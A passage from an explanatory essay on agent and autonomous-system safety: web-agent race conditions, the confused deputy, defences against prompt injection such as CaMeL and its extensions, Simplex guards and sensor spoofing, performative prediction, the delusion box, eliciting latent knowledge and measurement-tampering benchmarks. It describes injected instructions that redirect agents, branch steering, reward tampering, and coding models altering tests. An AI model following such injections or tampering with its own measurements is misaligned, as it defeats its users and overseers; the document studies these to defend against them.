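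$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

The second condition matters because most changes on a page are harmless. A new headline at the bottom doesn't change what the click does.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Some pages moved or covered a button. On others, the button stayed in place but its meaning changed. The agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. In the last group, a one-time password or CAPTCHA expired before the agent could submit it. The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and page. The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall between the agent reading the page and acting on it, so the result shows how rarely agents notice such a change but is weak evidence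 of how often one occurs.

Seven agents failed on every page. The other three passed every page with a moved or covered button, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. If the button disappears, their click usually fails instead of landing on something else. Programmers use a similar method for files. The program opens a file once and keeps using that open file, so nobody can swap in another under the same name. But the method can't detect when the right button buys a ticket at the wrong price, and all three failed on those pages.

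To fix this, Jiang and colleagues added monitors that record changes to a page's code and layout while the agent is planning. Just before the agent clicks, the software checks the record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one agent, with ten runs for each of the 14 pages. Without the check, every page caused a failure. A prompt warning the agent about page updates made no difference, but the check prevented all the failures and added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

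This result doesn't count needless cancellations, so an agent that never clicked would also have had no failures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can cause such cancellations. A hostile page could prevent the agent from ever acting by changing constantly, much as a spoofer can keep a cautious car at a standstill. The monitors also observe only the page in the browser, so they can't detect that the last ticket has sold if the page doesn't update.

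There is still a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. With one relevant change a minute, the chance of a change in that time is about 0.2%. This risk is acceptable for opening an article, but it is twice the threshold for an action whose failure would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless cancellation. Such an action needs a check and a click with no gap between them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could briefly freeze part of a page, or accept a click together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds. For a purchase, the natural place for the condition is in the order itself, such as an order to buy a ticket only if it is $600 or less. An honest seller's server can then check the price at the moment of sale.

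The same problem affects agents that read a file or a database record and act on it later, when another program may have changed it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 tasks to test this. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring the data for changes, and merging tools to check and act in one step reduced the share of executed runs with such a vulnerability only from 12% to 8%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ, and there is little else to compare them with. In July 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed just these two papers on the problem.

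### Whether a stopped system is safe

Designers of driverless cars often specify a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that the car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman points out that the name overstates the requirement. Under the standard's definition, the stop has to reduce the risk of a crash, but not to the lowest possible level. Cruise's robotaxi dragged the pedestrian because it was moving to reach such a state.

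No response is safe in every situation, as a few illustrative costs show.

| Situation | Stay put | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a traffic lane | 1 | 0 |
| Person under the car | 0 | 1,000 |
| On a railway crossing with a train coming | 1,000 | 0 |

After hitting something unidentified on a rail crossing, a car might estimate a 10% chance that a person is underneath and a 0.01% chance that a train is coming. Pulling over then has about 100 times the expected harm of staying put. If the car has broken down on the crossing without hitting anything, moving is the better choice. The safe state therefore depends on the car's beliefs about its surroundings, which it may have reason to doubt.

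Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should not move until it has established where all vulnerable road users are, including anyone underneath it, and that it should briefly wait for remote staff. Designers hesitate to do this because a stopped car blocks a lane. The public had already criticized Cruise heavily for robotaxis stranded in traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged the quick pull-over. A blocked lane can also delay an ambulance, so the wait shouldn't be indefinite.

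Some systems have no safe way to stop partway through a task. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and a robot arm that freezes may be holding a load over someone's hand. A software agent that stops after taking a customer's money but before recording the order leaves things worse than if it had finished or never started. For such tasks, designers have to decide in advance how the system will complete or undo what it has started.

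A separate, simpler system could decide when to intervene, so that the fallback doesn't depend on the main system's faulty estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such guards, but note that a guard for a self-driving car usually has to perceive other road users, which is hard without AI. The guard can then make mistakes too, though they may differ from the main system's if the guard is designed differently.

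The Volvo that Uber had converted came with such a guard, an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the radars of the two systems might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. According to the NTSB, Volvo's system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its cars so that Volvo's braking system stayed available while Uber's software was driving.

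## What an untrusted input may cause an agent to do

An agent often has to act before it can verify an input, but its designer can still limit what the input can cause it to do. A forged timetable may make a travel assistant name the wrong train, but it can't make the assistant spend the user's money unless the assistant has access to the user's payment card.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described how a compiler had destroyed billing records at a company that sold computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the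 compiler's permissions.

Hardy called this the *confused deputy* problem: a program has authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. Nobody had forged anything, and the compiler had read the file name correctly. As a remedy, Hardy favoured *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references to files that also carry the right to use them. If users have to pass a capability instead of a name, a user without permission to write to the billing file can't direct the compiler to write there, because they have no capability for that file.

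A language-model agent acts on its user's behalf and can often use the user's mailbox, files and money. A web page's author has no access to these, but a prompt injection in the page can lead the agent to use them for the author's purposes.

### Fixed permissions and changing beliefs

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, trace such failures through three stages. The agent forms a *belief* about the world from what it reads, then an *intention*, or plan, and then needs *permission* to carry it out. Phones and computers usually set permissions once, at installation or login, but the reliability of the agent's beliefs changes with every page it reads. Shi and colleagues call this the *trust-authorisation mismatch*. For example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or, after reading a hostile page,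 to search for password reset links, and the permission check would allow both.

They propose comparing trust with risk before every action:

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta$$

$T_B$ is a score for the belief, based on its source, the model's certainty, and whether repeated reasoning gives the same result. $T_I$ is a score for the plan, based on the tools it uses and the content they may return. $R_P$ is the highest of three risks: exposing confidential data, doing something irreversible, and affecting other systems. The agent acts alone if the ratio reaches a high threshold, asks the user if it falls between that threshold and a lower one, and otherwise refuses.

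In one example from Shi and colleagues, hidden text in an advertisement tells a phone assistant to transfer money to a stranger. The text scores 0.1 for its source and 0.9 for certainty, the plan scores 0.3, and the transfer has a risk of 1. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5. But if no trust score can exceed 1, the ratio for this risk can't exceed 1 either, so the rule would also refuse a transfer the user ordered. Their other example, with a risk of 0.9 and a threshold of 1.2, has the same flaw. Demanding more trust for riskier actions is sensible, but Shi and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration rather than measuring them.

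An attacker can also raise a model's certainty score for a false reading. The reading's source is a better basis for deciding what the agent may do, because ordinary software can record where a reading came from without relying on the model.

Shi and colleagues also argue that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever exceed its permissions. Software can still enforce those permissions by refusing a forbidden call when the agent makes it, which doesn't require predicting the agent's behavior.

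### How CaMeL sends Bob a document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which makes such refusals depend on where data came from. CaMeL extends a pattern from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) that splits the work between two language models. The *privileged* model makes the plan and never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the *quarantined* model, which has no tools.

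Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the main example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain its name and Bob's email address. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
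2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name from them.
3. Have it extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It stores each result in a variable and never passes the content to the privileged model. The quarantined model must return its answers in a fixed format, such as an email address.

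Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to include an instruction for any assistant to forward all the user's files, and has listed the attacker's own address as Bob's. The instruction has no effect, because the plan already exists and the quarantined model can't call a tool. But the false address is still accepted because it is in the right format, so under Willison's original pattern, step 5 would send the document to the attacker.

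CaMeL closes this gap with labels. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, each value carries a record of its *sources* and of its permitted *readers*. A value that the program computes from two others, $x$ and $y$, inherits restrictions from both:

$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(x) \cup \text{sources}(y) \qquad \text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

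If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dan another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. In the example, the labels might look like this:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Notes file, which others can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| Document name | Notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| Address | Notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
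| Document | User's drive, chosen by a name from the notes | The user and Bob |

Before step 5, the interpreter checks a policy. One common policy allows a message only if every recipient may read what it contains. The attacker isn't allowed to read the document, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user. A different policy would accept only addresses from trusted sources, such as the user's own contacts. This would also stop the attack, but it would block the genuine request too, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes and the label records only where an address came from, not whether it is right.

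### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, with injections that attackers might plant in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when there was no attack. None of 629 attacks succeeded, which puts the true success rate for attacks of this kind below about 0.5% (at 95% confidence). *SecureClaw* adapted CaMeL's code to fit its own test, and it presents a rival system, which completed 59 tasks.

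CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool outputs it will never see, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it needs a full description of each tool's output format to do reasonably well. CaMeL also uses more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

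CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran these tests with the data policies switched off, so no call could fail the way step 5 did. The full system would probably complete fewer tasks.

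Some tasks don't fit the design. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Julia's latest email, no one can write the plan without reading the email. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept this limit and recommend building agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks. Fides, a similar system from Microsoft, lets the planning model read untrusted text if it has to. The system then treats every later decision by that model as untrusted and blocks most consequential actions.

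CaMeL also detects a violation only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before anything runs. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL might analyse an alert at length before refusing the last call. CaMeLoT can detect beforehand that the plan lacks the approval step and have the model repair it. However, because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it can reject safe plans.

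*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that a value can reveal secret information without carrying a label. Suppose a program changes a value from "no" to "yes" only if a secret file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the value stays "no" and carries no label, even though it now reveals that the file doesn't mention a merger.

### When one agent instructs another

Many systems divide work among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protecting each one separately isn't enough. In their example, a coordinating agent has one agent fetch data on job applicants, then tells a second to send Julie a summary. The applicant database contains an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's planning model never receives that instruction, but its program inserts the summary into the message for the second agent. Although each agent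 follows its own rules, the second becomes a confused deputy because it treats the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model reads the injection and adds the email to its plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything from a tool, and the other carries data that the receiving planner can't read. They adapted AgentDojo to several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model:

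| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9% average without CaMeL. Testing GPT-5.5 with these attacks can't show any benefit from CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against that model. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection against hijacked plans doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

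### False values in permitted places

CaMeL can't stop a false value that the policy allows. Suppose the policy lets the assistant send documents to anyone in the company, and a colleague replaces Bob's address in the notes with her own. The address has the right format, and she is allowed to read the document, so step 5 goes ahead. If she changed the document's name instead, Bob would receive the wrong file. To detect either change, the system needs a second source, such as the company directory.

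Restricting an agent to certain types of action doesn't stop an attack that uses the same type of action as the user's task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) lists 14 such cases, including updates to a scheduled payment. The paper doesn't describe this as a core limitation, but it could let a fraudster redirect a genuine payment by changing the account number.

Policies also let most information through to the user. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, another system that controls where an agent's data may go, but without splitting the work between a planner and an executor. In one test, attackers planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. The paper criticizes the benchmark for counting this as a successful attack. That criticism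 is fair because the user was entitled to read the reviews, but the user might still believe the planted recommendation.

A false value can also select a harmful path through the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Its privileged model has no access to the screen, so it writes out in advance what to do in each situation it can predict. These plans contained 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. An attacker who knows that most plans begin by closing a cookie notice can disguise an advertisement as one. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks on it and opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, because the attacker influences which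 branch the agent follows without adding a step to the plan.

### Asking a person

When a policy blocks a call, the system usually asks the user whether to allow it. The user is then the last check on Bob's address, so how often the system asks and what it displays both matter.

Labels can reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planning model receives the policies and tries to avoid violating them. They counted the approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. The results below are for o3-mini.

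| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels violate a policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The study had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every attack, so the table measures interruptions but not how well people judge them.

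There is good reason to doubt that assumption. Kolluri and colleagues describe *confirmation fatigue*, in which people who see frequent prompts start approving them without careful thought. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it, and an agent may ask for approval far more often than people install apps. Approving by habit is also understandable, because if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a user who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time. Removing two thirds of the legitimate prompts would raise the share of attacks to only about one in 3,300.

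Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task, the endorsement authorises that too. The user would have to read the whole email carefully to notice it, whereas separate prompts would at least show the added task by itself.

The content of a prompt can also mislead. "Send Bob the contract he asked for?" sounds right even if the address belongs to someone else. If a language model that has read the notes writes this sentence, the attacker may influence the wording. The interpreter could instead display the address and state that it came from the meeting notes. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing labels and sources because an attacker can't alter the labels, but they leave the design to future work. Even then, an attacker could register an address that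 looks like Bob's.

An approval prompt can be accurate but incomplete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For instance, a user might approve copying a customer list into a project folder, then an hour later approve sharing that folder with a supplier. Neither prompt shows that the supplier will get the list. A system could warn the user if it kept a record of earlier actions. GAAP, one of the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

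Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of checks: reading public data needs only a basic check of its source, changes in the user's own files may need a quick confirmation, and payments or outgoing emails need stronger approval. This should leave people more attention for the cases that matter, but there is little evidence that it does. Baek and colleagues found that threats involving the interaction between people and agents received less testing than attacks through prompts, memory and tools.

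### Guards for machines

CaMeL's interpreter can check a tool call without any information about the world, because its labels record only where data came from and who may read it. But the harm a car's action does depends on the surroundings. Accelerating is safe on an empty road but dangerous behind a parked lorry, whichever input prompted it.

In the *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the machine. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a monitor hands control to it while it can still keep the machine safe. For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might only brake. It then has to take over when the distance $d$ falls to

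$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t_r$ the time before the brakes act, and $a$ the deceleration. At 72 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that distance is about 31 metres. A real system would add a margin. Whatever an attacker has led the complex controller to do, it can't keep the car accelerating beyond this point.

The second controller has to be simple because testing alone can't show that a complex one is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical failures in airliners must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and that confirming this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers who understand a system almost completely need less testing. If their analysis makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, a period without failures supports a prediction that it will run without failure for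 about ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI components, so they want safety to depend on simpler guards.

The main objection is that the monitor usually has to perceive the road too. The formula above needs the distance $d$, which an attacker may be able to forge. If a spoofed LiDAR pulse makes the obstacle appear 15 metres farther away than it is, the monitor reacts when the obstacle is only about 16 metres away, and the car hits it at 52 km/h. This can happen even with a verified controller, because the proof assumes that the distance is correct.

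Designers can respond by giving the guard different sensors. If the main system relies on cameras and LiDAR and the guard on radar, the attacker has to forge data from all three consistently. The guard's task can also be easier, since it only needs to detect that something solid is ahead, not identify it. The drawback is more false alarms. Where a guard can't work without AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest protecting it with further, simpler guards, the last of which engineers can verify by conventional means. As with sensor fusion, extra guards add little protection if they share an input that the attacker can corrupt.

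Designers can also narrow the conditions in which the machine operates. A shuttle that travels at 3 m/s on a fenced route and brakes at 3 m/s² needs less than two metres to stop, so a short-range distance sensor can cover its stopping distance without identifying what is ahead. The shuttle must stay within those conditions, however, and if it uses satellite navigation to follow its route, a spoofer may be able to lead it off. A fence and a motor that can't exceed 3 m/s enforce the route and speed limits without relying on sensor readings.

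## Actions that change the system's own later inputs

An agent's actions change what it later observes, and it can easily mistake the effects of those actions for independent evidence. A forecast can cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. An agent can read back its own earlier guess as a fact, and a system rewarded for a good reading can change the reading instead of the condition it measures.

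### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a navigation app reports that a bridge is quick to cross, more drivers take the bridge and the crossing slows down. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

Suppose that when an app forecasts a crossing time of $f$ minutes, the actual time is $45 - 0.5f$ minutes, because each minute cut from the forecast attracts enough drivers to add half a minute. In a second city, drivers react three times as strongly and the crossing takes $75 - 1.5f$ minutes. Each day, the app forecasts the time it measured the day before.

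| Day | Mild reaction: forecast → actual | Strong reaction: forecast → actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 → 32 | 26 → 36 |
| 2 | 32 → 29 | 36 → 21 |
| 3 | 29 → 30.5 | 21 → 43.5 |
| 4 | 30.5 → 29.75 | 43.5 → 9.75 |

A forecast of 30 minutes would come true in both cities. The time the app reports gets closer to 30 minutes every day in the first city but farther from it in the second, although the app always reports the previous day's time correctly.

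If an outcome stays within fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication. *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces this result to work from the 1950s by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. The result doesn't guarantee that retraining will find such a forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the model's error on one case $Z$. The *performative risk* is the average error on that data:

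$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the data that tests them. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining converges to a stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data responds to a change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves as the parameters change, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the slope of the error depends on the data. For the bridge and squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 in the first city and 1.5 in the second. The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but drivers' reactions can change if they learn to distrust the app.

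### When steering improves accuracy

A stable forecast can still be harmful. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The paper also analyses a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same formulas fit a simple version of the bank. Suppose half the applicants are risky and would default 60% of the time if the bank forecast a 50% chance of default, while the other half would default 40% of the time at the same forecast. In both groups, the default rate rises or falls by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast rises or falls.

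| Model | Forecast for risky applicants | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Lowest error after deployment | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The model with the lowest error overstates the risk by more than three percentage points. Its error is still the lowest because it pushes the risky applicants towards default and the others away from it, which makes both groups easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A bank that only retrains on its latest data would end up with the stable model, but one that tried different models and kept the most accurate could steer without intending to.

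Even the stable model causes some defaults, but the bank can't see this in its records because the forecasts match the outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but shows that they are often undesirable. To measure its effect on defaults, the bank could randomly offer different interest rates to some similar applicants.

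Some predictions are meant to influence the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical prediction that helps prevent the illness it warns of. If a hospital then retrains the model on data from those patients that omits their treatment, the model may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

### An agent's own notes as evidence

An agent that works for hours relies on notes and logs it wrote earlier. Suppose it is 80% sure that a backup has finished and writes "backup complete". If it later treats the note as an independent record that is right 95% of the time, the odds rise from 4:1 to 76:1, and it becomes 98.7% sure. If a summary repeats the line and the agent counts that too, it becomes 99.9% sure. It should still be 80% sure, because it has learned nothing new about the backup.

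An agent can also misread the effects of its own actions. Suppose it creates a settings file, and the software running the agent later shortens the session history, dropping the record of that step. When the agent finds the file, it may conclude that the user chose those settings. A reliable record of the agent's actions would prevent this mistake.

Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. It wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, relied on that conclusion, and dismissed real reactions as scripted. Anthropic counted only break-ins, so its figures don't measure how often agents mislead themselves in ordinary work.

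Small errors can add up over a long task. If an agent writes 50 notes and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 39% chance that at least one is. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that persistent context and multi-step tool use can turn a small compromise into a failure of the whole task. The paper is about security, but an honest mistake can spread in the same way.

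Training can extend the loop beyond one agent. Liu and colleagues describe how a robot may store the result of a successful attack as legitimate experience. They also warn that a corrupted world model can generate many false training examples for robots that never encountered the original attack.

An agent can partly remedy this by recording in its notes how it knows something. "The backup command reported success at 14:05" supports a later decision much better than "backup complete", and if a note says "assumed, not checked", the agent knows not to rely on it. The agent should still check the backup again before deleting the original data, because losing the data would be much worse than spending time on another check.

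### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They imagined a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box, which converts the true observation $o_t^e$ into the one the agent receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o_t^e)$$

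An agent that maximises reward can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than $P$, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

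$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, it will do so once it is 67% sure the box exists. If the average reward is 0.9, it must be 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would generate the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would feed itself a predictable sequence, an extreme version of the bank's steering. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it can't learn much about the world from output it has programmed itself.

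The argument shows that a goal defined only by inputs gives a capable maximiser a reason to control those inputs. It assumes an ideal agent that no computer could run, which has explored enough to believe in the box and loses nothing by using it. Ring and Orseau present most of their reasoning as informal arguments, not proofs. The argument also doesn't show that a model trained with rewards will try to maximise reward. Training may instead produce habits that earned reward in the past. Whether these include tampering depends on what the model did during training.

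Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its inputs. The agent then gets no closer to its goal by creating a reading it knows is false. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail seriously in much simpler ways anyway. That reply is fair for an agent that already has its goal, but developers training a model still have to judge its success from readings, which the model may be able to alter.

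### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this problem for developers in a December 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One model predicts what the cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. According to the passage quoted in *core assumptions of elk*, the plans can be so complicated that people can't tell whether the diamond is safe or has been replaced with a fake.

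To predict camera footage correctly, a model may have to represent that somebody will tamper with the camera. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* states the aim as distinguishing predictions in which a diamond really stays in the vault from predictions in which it only appears to.

The obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions about the diamond, using cases that people understand well enough to label. These labels can't distinguish a model that reports what it has inferred about the diamond from one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, because both give the same answers in those cases. Their answers differ only when the footage is deceptive.

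The example assumes that the predictor represents the diamond's true location in a form that training could extract. It is a thought experiment, so it provides no evidence of how often a trained model would give the wrong kind of answer. ARC also set a deliberately high standard in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, asking for a strategy with no conceivable counterexample, even one that might never arise in practice.

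### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying the problem. In each, several measurements are meant to indicate whether a good outcome occurred. The trusted examples are simple ones in which the measurements are always right. The others include *fake positives*, in which every measurement is positive but the good outcome did not occur.

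The diamond dataset consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a simulated vault. Each program then measures the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and prints a description of the contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains, and altered code supplies the correct shine and description. Each version of the training set has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 others, of which 10% are fake positives.

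The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for traces of tampering in the models' internal representations. One method trains a simple classifier to recognise when the measurements disagree, on the theory that a failed attempt at tampering resembles a successful one. None of the detection methods was trained on the true answers for the harder examples.

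| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is it still in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Will an AI's plan reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find in three checks | Disagreement classifier best, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Did a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | Disagreement classifier better than the baselines |
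| Program correctness | Is the program correct? | Five to ten tests | No method clearly better than the baselines |

Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no method came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but they contradict this in their discussion, where they write that some methods almost matched it on the diamonds and stories. The failure on programs is easier to explain. The model was poor at predicting the test results, and failed tampering left no clear evidence in that dataset, since an ordinary bug can also make some tests pass and others fail.

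The researchers created the fake positives themselves, so the study isn't evidence that models tamper. But since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported coding models that altered tests or scoring programs instead of solving the task. The researchers also didn't test the detection methods on a model that was trying to evade them.

### Whether better sensors would solve the problem

A developer could respond by adding cameras, hiding some of them, or inspecting the vault afterwards. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each could fail. The AI might find the hidden cameras, or infer where they are from the developer's past behaviour. It might also corrupt the inspection instruments. An inspection designed by another AI could itself tamper with the vault. In ARC's most extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with imitations that react realistically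 to almost any test.

These counterexamples show that extra sensors can't guarantee success against an arbitrarily capable AI, but such sensors may still help against a real one. ARC claims only that the failures are possible. Roger and colleagues point out that an AI that hacks only one of two cameras leaves blatantly inconsistent footage. To succeed, it has to defeat both cameras and make the forged footage agree.

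Independent measurements therefore make tampering riskier. Suppose an AI can falsify each measurement undetected with probability $q$, independently. Undetected tampering earns 1, detection costs 1, and honest work earns 0.3 on average. With $n$ measurements, tampering pays only if

$$q^n - (1 - q^n) > 0.3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q^n > 0.65$$

If $q$ is 80%, tampering works better than honest work with one measurement but not with two. If $q$ is 99%, it takes 43 measurements to make honest work the better option. Harder tasks also make tampering more attractive, because honest work succeeds less often. As in sensor fusion, extra measurements add little protection if they all pass through one computer that the AI can alter.

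If developers train a model with penalties for the tampering they detect, only undetected tampering still earns reward, so the model may learn to hide it better. A developer could keep some measurements out of training and use them only to check the finished model, but this stops working once the developer also uses those measurements to choose between models.

For software, the developer can run the tests on a separate machine where the model can't edit them, but those tests can still be too weak. Roger and colleagues give the example of a function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 without any tampering. Testing 1 + 2 would expose the error, but in a larger program the developer may not know which test is missing.
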